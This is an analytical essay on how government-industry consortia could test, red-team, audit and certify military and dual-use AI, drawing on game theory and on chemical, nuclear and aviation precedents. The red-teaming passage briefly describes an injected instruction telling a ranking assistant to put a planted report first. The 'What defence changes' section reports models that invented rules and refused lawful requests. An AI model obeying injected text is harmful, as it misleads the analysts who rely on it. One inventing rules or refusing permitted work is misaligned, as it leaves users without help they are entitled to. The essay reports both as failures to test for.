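# Public-private consortia for testing and certifying defence-relevant AI

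## What defence-relevant AI is, and what a shared safety body does

Defence-relevant AI means both AI that armed forces use and civilian AI whose abilities, such as hacking or knowledge of weapons, matter to national security. Commercial companies build much of it. A government that wants to know whether such a system is safe therefore depends on the developer, meaning the company that built the model or weapon system. The developer has the training records, the engineers and often the only serious test results. A public-private consortium is one way to manage that dependence. Several developers and at least one government agency set up a standing body and share safety work under written terms. The body's staff might test members' systems, attack them to find weaknesses, check whether members keep their promises, or issue certificates.

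### Three kinds of defence-relevant AI

The most widely used kind of defence-relevant AI is the general-purpose model, which an armed force buys much as an office buys software. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War) opened GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial chatbots for back-office work. Google's Gemini came first, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model in August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An official quoted by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* said that by late September 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal, and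 about half a million used it nearly every day. The same official said the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks.

Purpose-built systems do a particular military job. They include armed drones, autonomous guns and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven then proposes which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Its users doubled to more than 100,000 between January and September 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

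Defence-relevant AI also includes civilian models with dangerous abilities, even if no armed force buys them. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a hostile state. The trade outlet C4ISRNet covered the Pentagon's first large contracts with frontier developers in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). In July 2026 it carried a report that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the same month both companies disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes, in incidents involving hacking abilities. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) warns that a system under evaluation can harm organisations that did not train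 it, do not host it and have no part in the test.

The line between general-purpose and military AI is not fixed. Klare writes that in late 2024 the makers of Maven merged Anthropic's Claude into it, so a general-purpose model became a component of a targeting system. Any tests Claude had passed as a chatbot were for a different use.

### Four checks on one product

An intelligence analyst might use an AI assistant to rank the reports of sightings that arrive all day. A patrol reports a truck carrying a launcher, a drone operator reports what may be the same truck, and an informant has heard about a convoy. The assistant runs on a commercial language model and puts the most likely and most urgent reports first.

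**Evaluation** measures what the assistant does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading developers, uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Testers could give the assistant two thousand old reports whose truth later came out and count how many of the real launchers it ranks in the top twenty. Richard and colleagues divide evaluation into testing, which produces the count, and evaluation proper, which judges the count against stated criteria. Somebody must therefore write down before the test whether a result such as nine in ten launchers is good enough.

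In **red teaming**, people or programs play the adversary and try to make the assistant fail. For example, they file reports of one invented convoy under six different sources, or hide an instruction in a report's text telling the model to rank that report first. A good score on the old reports doesn't show that the assistant can withstand these attacks, because nobody wrote those reports to fool it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon do this work in-house, since vendors are unlikely to reproduce its classified threat models.

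An **audit** examines the company behind the product. Suppose the developer promised to keep the two thousand test reports out of its training data and to warn the customer before changing the underlying model. An outside auditor reads the training records and release logs to check whether it kept both promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls confirming a single claim "verification", and proposes that auditors combine this with evaluation against standards, using non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest, the auditor tries to rule out deception by the developer as well as honest error, which takes much more time and money.

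**Certification** is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a written standard. The standard for the assistant might require a minimum score, resistance to listed attacks and a visible source for every report, and it could add ethical requirements. A sensible certificate would name the software version, the data feeds and the permitted use, because the evidence behind it goes out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, fresh data and new tools. An update by the model supplier could invalidate the evidence even if the defence ministry changed nothing.

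Readers should also check what a certificate covers. ChatGPT and Grok hold a Pentagon authorisation called Impact Level 5, which, as Vincent explains, concerns computing environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. It does not cover whether a chatbot's answers are right.

Passing all four checks does not guarantee that analysts will get the assistant. Richard and colleagues stress that the decision to field it rests with an authority, usually outside the test organisation, that weighs the results against need, cost and schedule. A commander who needs a system urgently can field one that performed badly in testing.

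### How a safe model ends up in an unsafe system

In 2019, during the US raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and took the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn*, a critical investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, and relies on a recent book by Katrina Manson for Maven's role in it. The software worked as a detector, since there was a vehicle, but it had no way to establish who was inside.

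System safety, the engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of its parts, according to *When Openness Fails* (2025). Richard and colleagues apply this idea to military AI at three nested levels: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software), and the deployed system (agents and operators working inside an organisation). Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, the imagined assistant might rank reports perfectly while a second program, which also passes its own tests, shortens each report to fit the screen and drops the word "unconfirmed".

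The Minab strike is a much worse example. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives 157 identified dead, 123 of them children. Klare leaves AI's part in it open, citing a preliminary military assessment that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but also officials who thought new technology an unlikely cause. The failures that reporters have documented lay mostly around the software:

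- **Data.** The building had once belonged to a military base. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, public entrances and a painted sports field, but US target data still labelled it as part of the base, according to the legal forum Just Security.
- **Interface.** An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. This comes from the Los Angeles Times by way of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
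- **Operators.** Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency", according to unnamed sources of Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- **Rules of use.** US doctrine made it optional to vet the intelligence behind a target. Whether anyone did so before this strike remains unclear, The Decoder reports.

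Even a flawless ranking model in that chain would have ranked the site as a naval facility, because its input record listed the site as one.

People at the end of the chain are harder to predict than this case suggests. They can trust software too much or too little, and a test of the software alone would catch neither problem. The usual worry is automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found, in an experiment, that a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone to it than the general public. This is real counter-evidence, but academy respondents in an experiment differ from officers approving strikes at wartime speed, and the study calls for repeats with other ranks and services. In a US programme on autonomous air combat, the problem was distrust. Expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because its tactics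 looked strange to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that benchmark scores, which come from standard sets of test tasks, often fail to predict how a system performs in actual use. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. AI agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that remembers past sessions changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the record does not support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that it can support narrow claims tied to a bounded mission, provided the test methods mature. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that a developer can meet every requirement of a safety framework while the system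 it governs stays unsafe.

Model-level testing is still worthwhile, because a fix to a frontier model improves every product built on it, and only the developer can make that fix. But the armed force has the data and the operators, and it sets the rules of use. Neither side can test the whole system alone, which is the best argument for putting both in one body.

### What defence changes

Secrecy limits testers' access to what they need to test. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, as one of its officials told the conference Harper covered, and secure computing is scarce and expensive. Secrecy also slows learning from accidents. US Central Command restricted the Minab interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them. In late July, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked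 how analysts could formally raise doubts about a target and when the Pentagon would release its report. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), published by the left-leaning outlet Common Dreams, reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

The state is also the dominant buyer, at least of weapons and targeting systems. The contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in 2025. A supplier that depends on one customer has little reason to publicise that customer's failures. Developers of general-purpose models have many other clients and more room to refuse. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use what it bought for whatever its leaders deem "lawful purposes". The Pentagon then declared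 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026. Whatever the final legal outcome, a developer can promise less when its customer claims the right to decide how a model is used, because the developer cannot vouch for uses it neither controls nor sees.

In war, an opponent also studies a fielded system and adapts to it. Publishing a list of weaknesses would be good practice for a civilian product, but an opponent can use such a list as instructions for attacking a military one. "Safe" also means something different in military use. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test tasks based on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action and that others refused lawful requests. A civilian safety test might score such a refusal as caution, but it is a failure for a unit relying on the answer.

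### What sets a consortium apart

Under a **one-to-one testing agreement**, the developer of the sighting assistant lets a single agency examine it, and the two can keep the findings to themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant such access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A **procurement rule** makes testing a condition of sale. It applies to any company that wants to sell to the ministry, but not to a civilian model that the ministry never buys. A **regulator** acts under law and can bind or punish companies without their agreement.

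A **consortium** has only the powers its members gave it in writing, which are fewer than a regulator's, but it can examine several developers' systems side by side. The forms can also be combined, for instance when a ministry buys only from companies that hold a consortium's certificate.

The reasons for sharing a safety body are mostly practical. Few people both understand frontier models and hold a security clearance, and separate programmes would compete for them. Without common tests, each vendor and each military service writes its own. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes the Pentagon's efforts as ad hoc and vendor-led, and recommends a central repository. Different companies' systems can also fail in the same way. For example, a planted report that fools one company's ranking assistant may well fool another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that assessors who work with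 several companies can spot such patterns and pass on the remedy. All of these benefits are smaller if a large developer does not take part.

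## Why voluntary safety commitments break down

A developer can also join a consortium, sign its terms and then quietly skip the testing. Even a careful developer may do this, because testing takes money and time, and developers know they can lose a contract to a competitor that skips it.

### Two developers and one contract

Suppose two developers bid for a defence contract worth 200 million dollars. Thorough safety testing costs 10 million. If both test, or if neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. But testing takes months, so if only one developer tests, its chance falls to 40%. Untested systems also cause more accidents, and an accident hurts both developers because the ministry may freeze the whole programme. Each developer that skips testing therefore adds 10 million dollars to each developer's expected accident losses.

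A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 200 million, minus any testing cost, minus the accident losses. In millions of dollars:

- If both test, each gets 50% of 200, minus 10 for the tests, which makes 90.
- If both skip, each gets 50% of 200, minus 20 in accident losses, which makes 80.
- If only one skips, the skipper gets 60% of 200, minus 10 in accident losses, which makes 110. The tester gets 40% of 200, minus 10 for its tests and 10 for the accidents its rival may cause, which makes 60.

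| Payoffs to A and B, in millions | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 90 and 90 | 60 and 110 |
| **A skips** | 110 and 60 | 80 and 80 |

If B tests, A does better by skipping (110 against 90). If B skips, A still does better by skipping (80 against 60). B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 80 each when they could have had 90. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test makes no difference if there is no penalty for breaking it. The same applies to any voluntary pledge, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six companies signed in September 2026.

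Skipping the tests gains a developer 20 million dollars whatever its rival does. The developer saves 10 million on testing but takes on 10 million in accident losses, so those two cancel out. The 20 million comes from raising its chance of winning a 200 million dollar contract by ten percentage points. In this example, the whole incentive to skip exists because the buyer rewards the faster bidder. If the buyer stopped doing so, testing and skipping would be equally profitable, and a token penalty for skipping would make testing the better choice. If the buyer were in more of a hurry, and a lone tester's chance of winning fell to 30%, the incentive to skip would double to 40 million.

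### What a penalty or a bar would change

An expected penalty above 20 million for skipping makes testing the better choice. At 25 million, the payoff from skipping when the rival tests drops from 110 million to 85 million, which is less than the 90 million from testing. When the rival also skips, it drops from 80 million to 55 million, which is less than the 60 million from testing.

The expected penalty for skipping the tests is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one in four members who skip them, the fine has to exceed 80 million, or eight times the cost of the tests, to deter them. A voluntary body is unlikely to collect that from a member who can resign. Improving detection would be easier, because if inspectors catch four in five, any fine above 25 million is enough.

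The buyer has a stronger tool: it can refuse bids from developers that have not tested. If the refusal always keeps them out, a developer that skips testing gets nothing. One that tests gets 90 if its rival also tests, and 190 if its rival does not, because it is then certain to win.

The bar also works when detection is poor. Suppose inspectors again catch one skipper in four, and the only consequence is exclusion. Against a rival that tests, a skipper now expects three-quarters of 110, or 82.5, which is less than 90. No fine is necessary, because the developer stands to lose the contract itself. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 18%, and it is slightly lower if the rival skips too. (This assumes that a barred system never enters service and so causes no accidents.)

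A buyer that wants speed can remove this deterrent. If officials waive half of the exclusions because they need the system this year, only one in eight firms that skip testing loses the contract. The expected payoff from skipping against a firm that tests rises back to about 96, which makes skipping the better choice again. The same problem arises with a sole supplier, because a ministry with no alternative will find it hard to enforce the bar at all.

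*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that developers racing to build artificial general intelligence face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises the risks to the racer, that the rewards may be smaller than advocates of racing think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the two-developer example, this amounts to a claim about accident losses. If skipping tests cost a developer more than 30 million in its own accidents, instead of 10 million, testing would be the better choice even without a penalty.

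That may be realistic for a consumer chatbot whose maker could quickly lose its reputation, but it is less convincing for a targeting system. The people it might kill by mistake are not the developer's customers, and the armed force can keep the accident secret. The 10 million in the example covers only the two companies' losses, so the total harm from skipping is larger than the table shows.

### Free riders, weak members and easy certificates

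A consortium that solves the testing dilemma can still fail in other ways, such as free riding on shared results. Suppose a red-team campaign costs 6 million dollars and its findings save each of ten members 2 million. The group saves 20 million, but the member that pays for the campaign saves only 2 million, so each member waits for another to pay.

Companies outside the consortium can also wait for others to pay. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. A consortium could show its findings only to those who pay, but outsiders' products would then keep the flaw. The problem eases if one member is large enough to gain more than 6 million by itself, because it will then pay for the campaign despite the free riders.

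*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection and moral hazard as problems alongside free riding. Adverse selection means that the wrong firms join. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, membership is most valuable to the company that would look worst without it. Moral hazard means that a firm puts less effort into safety after joining because membership shields it from scrutiny. Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to see members' actual performance, so a consortium that publishes no results, even for good security reasons, is especially exposed to them.

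Developers can also shop for an easier certifier. Suppose the ministry accepts certificates from two firms. One runs the full 10 million dollar test over several months, and the other charges 2 million and finishes in a fortnight. A developer that picks the quick certifier while its rival picks the thorough one keeps its 60% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 120 million dollars, minus 2 million for the certificate and 10 million for accidents, or 108 million. The bar on untested bidders doesn't stop it, since it holds a valid certificate. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it examines also has a reason to offer the quick test. The ministry could prevent this by assigning the certifier itself or allowing only one.

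The standard can also be weak. If five members would accept tests costing up to 12, 10, 8, 5 and 1 million dollars respectively, a rule that everyone must agree would set the standard at 1 million. A majority vote would allow 8 million, but the two least willing members might leave, and one of them might be the developer that the armed forces rely on most. A consortium will struggle to keep both a strict standard and all its members unless they lose something by leaving.

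### What models of AI races add

The two-developer example covers one decision, but real developers decide repeatedly, watch each other and can make promises. Economists and evolutionary game theorists have modelled this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they assume developers can see.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled developers who choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes its model as a static race, so, much like the table above, the model leaves out how developers watch and react to a rival.

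Han and colleagues built a family of models with many rounds. In the first, *To regulate or not* (2019), reaching dominance in some field of AI takes a number of development steps. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for a single round. The two developers split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, the safe developer pays *c*, and the unsafe speed is *s*:

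- Two safe developers get *b*/2 − *c* each.
- Two unsafe developers get *b*/2 each.
- When they differ, the unsafe one gets *sb*/(*s* + 1) and the safe one gets *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*.

With *b* = 12, *c* = 1 and *s* = 2, two safe developers get 5 each and two unsafe ones get 6 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 8 and the safe one gets 3. Within any one round, a developer therefore always does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. The only deterrent is the risk of a disaster, which in the baseline model falls on the unsafe developer alone. That assumption is generous for defence, where the victims may be soldiers or civilians.

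The group then added pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two players can agree beforehand to act safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. Nobody punishes a player that refuses and then acts unsafely. A player that signs and then acts unsafely can be slowed down, either by the other player, which loses some speed itself, or by an outside institution. With the numbers above, a player whose speed falls from 2 to 0.5 for breaking its pledge would get 4 per round instead of 8, which is less than the 5 it would have got by staying safe. The group's later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that such pledges produce high levels of the behaviour that is best for everyone.

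The condition that both developers must sign is important because it removes the risk of signing first. In the example of the 200 million dollar contract, the pledge might carry an expected penalty of 25 million for skipping tests. If it binds each developer on signing, one that signs alone will test and get 60 million, so neither wants to go first. If it takes effect only when both have signed, both sign and test, and each gets 90 million instead of 80 million. A consortium could do the same by writing terms that apply only once a named set of developers has joined.

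These pledges still depend on a sanction, and the punisher can apply it only by knowing what the other player did in the previous round, which is the main difficulty in practice. A consortium also cannot simply slow a company down. The nearest it could come would be to withhold test facilities, data or access to contracts.

Fudenberg and Koh examine this question of who can observe what. They start from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In their model, each of two identical firms keeps advancing a technology until it decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits rises with how advanced the leading firm is.

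The race has a limit when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. A firm weighs how fast further development raises its profits against the risk of disaster over the same period. If another month would raise profits by 3% at a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. At some point the risk catches up with the gain, and a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. Neither firm goes past that point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will stop too.

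Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If firms learn of a stop very slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops alone gets no response from its rival in time. If they learn of it fairly quickly, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, they overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks as detection gets faster.

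The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, disaster is certain. With a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. Half-measures by a consortium, such as a monthly exchange of vague assurances, might therefore encourage each member to wait for the others.

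The model leaves out much that matters in defence. In the model, the risk comes from developing the technology and disappears once both firms stop, but most of the military failures in the previous section happened when systems were in use. Stopping is also permanent in the model, but a developer that tests one release can skip testing the next.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate earnings but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study concludes that unsafe choices grew out of early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as general appetite for risk. It recommends reducing competitive pressure,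 not only individual risk. Participants in a laboratory game are not company boards, but a consortium could reduce the fear of falling behind by promptly telling members that their rivals are still testing.

### Chemicals: a pledge without penalties

The American chemical industry has tried a large safety pledge with almost no enforcement. In the 1980s a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, six codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

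*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes how weakly the codes were enforced. Members assessed their own progress each year on a form signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes also required actions without specifying how much companies had to do, so a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Such a loose standard is roughly what one would expect if the least willing member has to accept it.

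To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate.

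Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, which fits the theory of adverse selection. But the weak performers had been members from the start. Dirty firms did not rush to join after 1990, and clean ones did not leave. Large, well-known companies were also more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. An outsider could therefore learn little from membership about whether a firm was careful.

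Members also improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms found no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement. They also acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the beginning.

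The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but a comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care was probably not the reason, at least among its own members. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked like a success. Improvement sped up among the firms outside it, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to those firms.

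A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join, for example by using their membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. It estimates that plants of firms in Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants of other firms. This is a large gap, given that pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

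The record on accidents looks better, however. Statistical comparisons over the same years suggest that members' plants had between 0.66 and 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One possible reason is that a plant's owner loses a great deal in an explosion but can leave the neighbours to bear the harm from pollution. In terms of the two-developer example, the skipper's own accident loss was already high, so the codes called for something firms already had reason to do.

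Adding outside checks may not be enough to fix weak self-assessment. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which compared 1,460 facilities of members and non-members between 1995 and 2010, found that this had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, but the result suggests that adding a certifier to codes about management procedures, with no target for results, may not achieve much.

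### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

Supporters of self-regulation like to cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Around 2010 it covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each site. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from other utilities. The institute paid industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

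The institute then graded each plant from 1 to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year the institute's president read them out to all 26 chief executives in a closed room, and any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurance company also charged badly rated plants more. A utility could leave the institute, but doing so would have put its insurance at risk.

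James Ellis, a former head of the institute, credits its success to chief executives' involvement, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. He is not a neutral source, but there is evidence that the institute could get members to take expensive steps. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

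From 1984, the institute's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner did not do enough about them. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs. The institute's criticism was powerful because a regulator could act on it; years of peer pressure alone had not solved the problem.

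King and Lenox name three differences from the chemical industry: fewer companies were involved, government regulation limited the competition between them, and the regulator could punish members that cheated. All three make the two-developer dilemma milder. For example, a utility that spent an extra month on safety was unlikely to lose its customers to a neighbouring utility.

The institute's own contribution to safety is harder to establish. American plants became much safer after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and equipment and training improved. Every operator was a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

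### The 737 MAX: when the manufacturer certifies itself

Unlike the chemical programme, aviation has a regulator, detailed legal standards and compulsory certification. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under this system. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how this got past the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is openly angry towards both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

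The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, because it cannot employ enough specialists for every part of every aircraft. Under the current system, some Boeing employees act as authorised representatives of the FAA, checking whether Boeing's designs meet the rules while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The FAA was meant to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep the new and dangerous ones.

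The FAA delegated a growing share of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had around 1,500 representatives. That is more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer, and some of those engineers also had their own certification work.

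Meanwhile Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee also reports that in 2013 Boeing preferred not to present MCAS as a new function, which would have meant more scrutiny and more training, and that a representative agreed.

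Often, no rule required the representatives to pass such information on. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were part of the problem. The FAA let Boeing supply the certification staff itself, so Boeing had no need to look for a lenient certifier.

Delegation doesn't always end this way. US airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work on their own aircraft. The committee also examined only Boeing's programme, and it blamed design mistakes as well as weak oversight. Delegation was particularly dangerous in the MAX case because it expanded to cover a new safety-critical system, under commercial pressure, when the FAA had too few people to notice.

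### What carries over to AI

A handful of companies build most frontier AI models, so their chief executives, like those of nuclear utilities, could meet in one room and hear each other's grades. But AI developers compete fiercely for the same customers, as chemical companies do. Grades alone would probably influence them less than they influenced utilities, whose income was more secure. A consortium would need to tie good grades to something developers want, such as the right to bid for defence contracts.

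The nuclear institute is a more encouraging example, because it put pressure on members while keeping their grades from the public. The pressure worked because the grades were seen by other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator. A defence consortium that cannot publish a list of weaknesses could similarly share its grades with cleared executives and procurement officials. But it would lose the kind of independent check that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox could judge that programme only because the law forced every plant, member or not, to report its emissions in the same format. They point out that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent inventory.

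Technical differences also limit the comparison. Nuclear inspectors visited fixed sites with a few well-known reactor designs, and could return two years later to much the same plant. An AI model or its tools may change several times in that period. The FAA also had decades of accident data and written standards to work from, which testers of AI agents do not have.

AI testing has almost the same staffing problem as aircraft certification. A government agency that examines frontier models will depend on developers' engineers, as the FAA depends on Boeing's, and will face the same pressure to delegate more as deadlines approach. A consortium can guard against this by specifying at the start which tests developers may never run on their own models, and by requiring anyone who tests on its behalf to report safety problems directly to it. It should also count the tasks it delegates, because the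 number the FAA delegated for a single aircraft nearly tripled in about three years.

Above all, AI lacks an equivalent of the nuclear regulator. In defence, the buyer can partly fill that role because it can refuse untested systems without any new law, but it has no such power over civilian models it never buys.

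## Choosing the form of the body

A ministry can deter developers from skipping tests by refusing to buy from those that do, and chief executives can pressure each other by comparing grades in private. Both methods need a body with the right powers, but most joint bodies founded since 2023 lack them. Their members' agreements range from research contracts to one-page pledges.

The founders of such a body must decide who may join, what members sign, who pays, whether staff can handle classified material, and whether they can refuse to approve a product. These choices constrain each other. For example, a body that handles classified material can admit only cleared people, which keeps it small.

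### Research consortia

The AI Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is the largest American example. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), and more than 280 organisations joined. The founding list from NIST (2024) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and Palantir, the maker of Maven. NIST also lists Lockheed Martin and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton offered its expertise in national security and attacks on machine learning.

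Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner. Joining is free, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space.

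Foreign organisations can apply to join NIST's AI consortium at any time, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out strict rules for members. The agreement must name everyone who helps with the research, even temporarily. Members must use fixed wording to describe their role in public, and must clear opinion articles with NIST first. The wording includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and endorses none. This stops a careless vendor from presenting membership as proof of safety, which is how adverse selection usually begins. However, because NIST does not evaluate products under the consortium, the consortium also cannot refuse to approve one.

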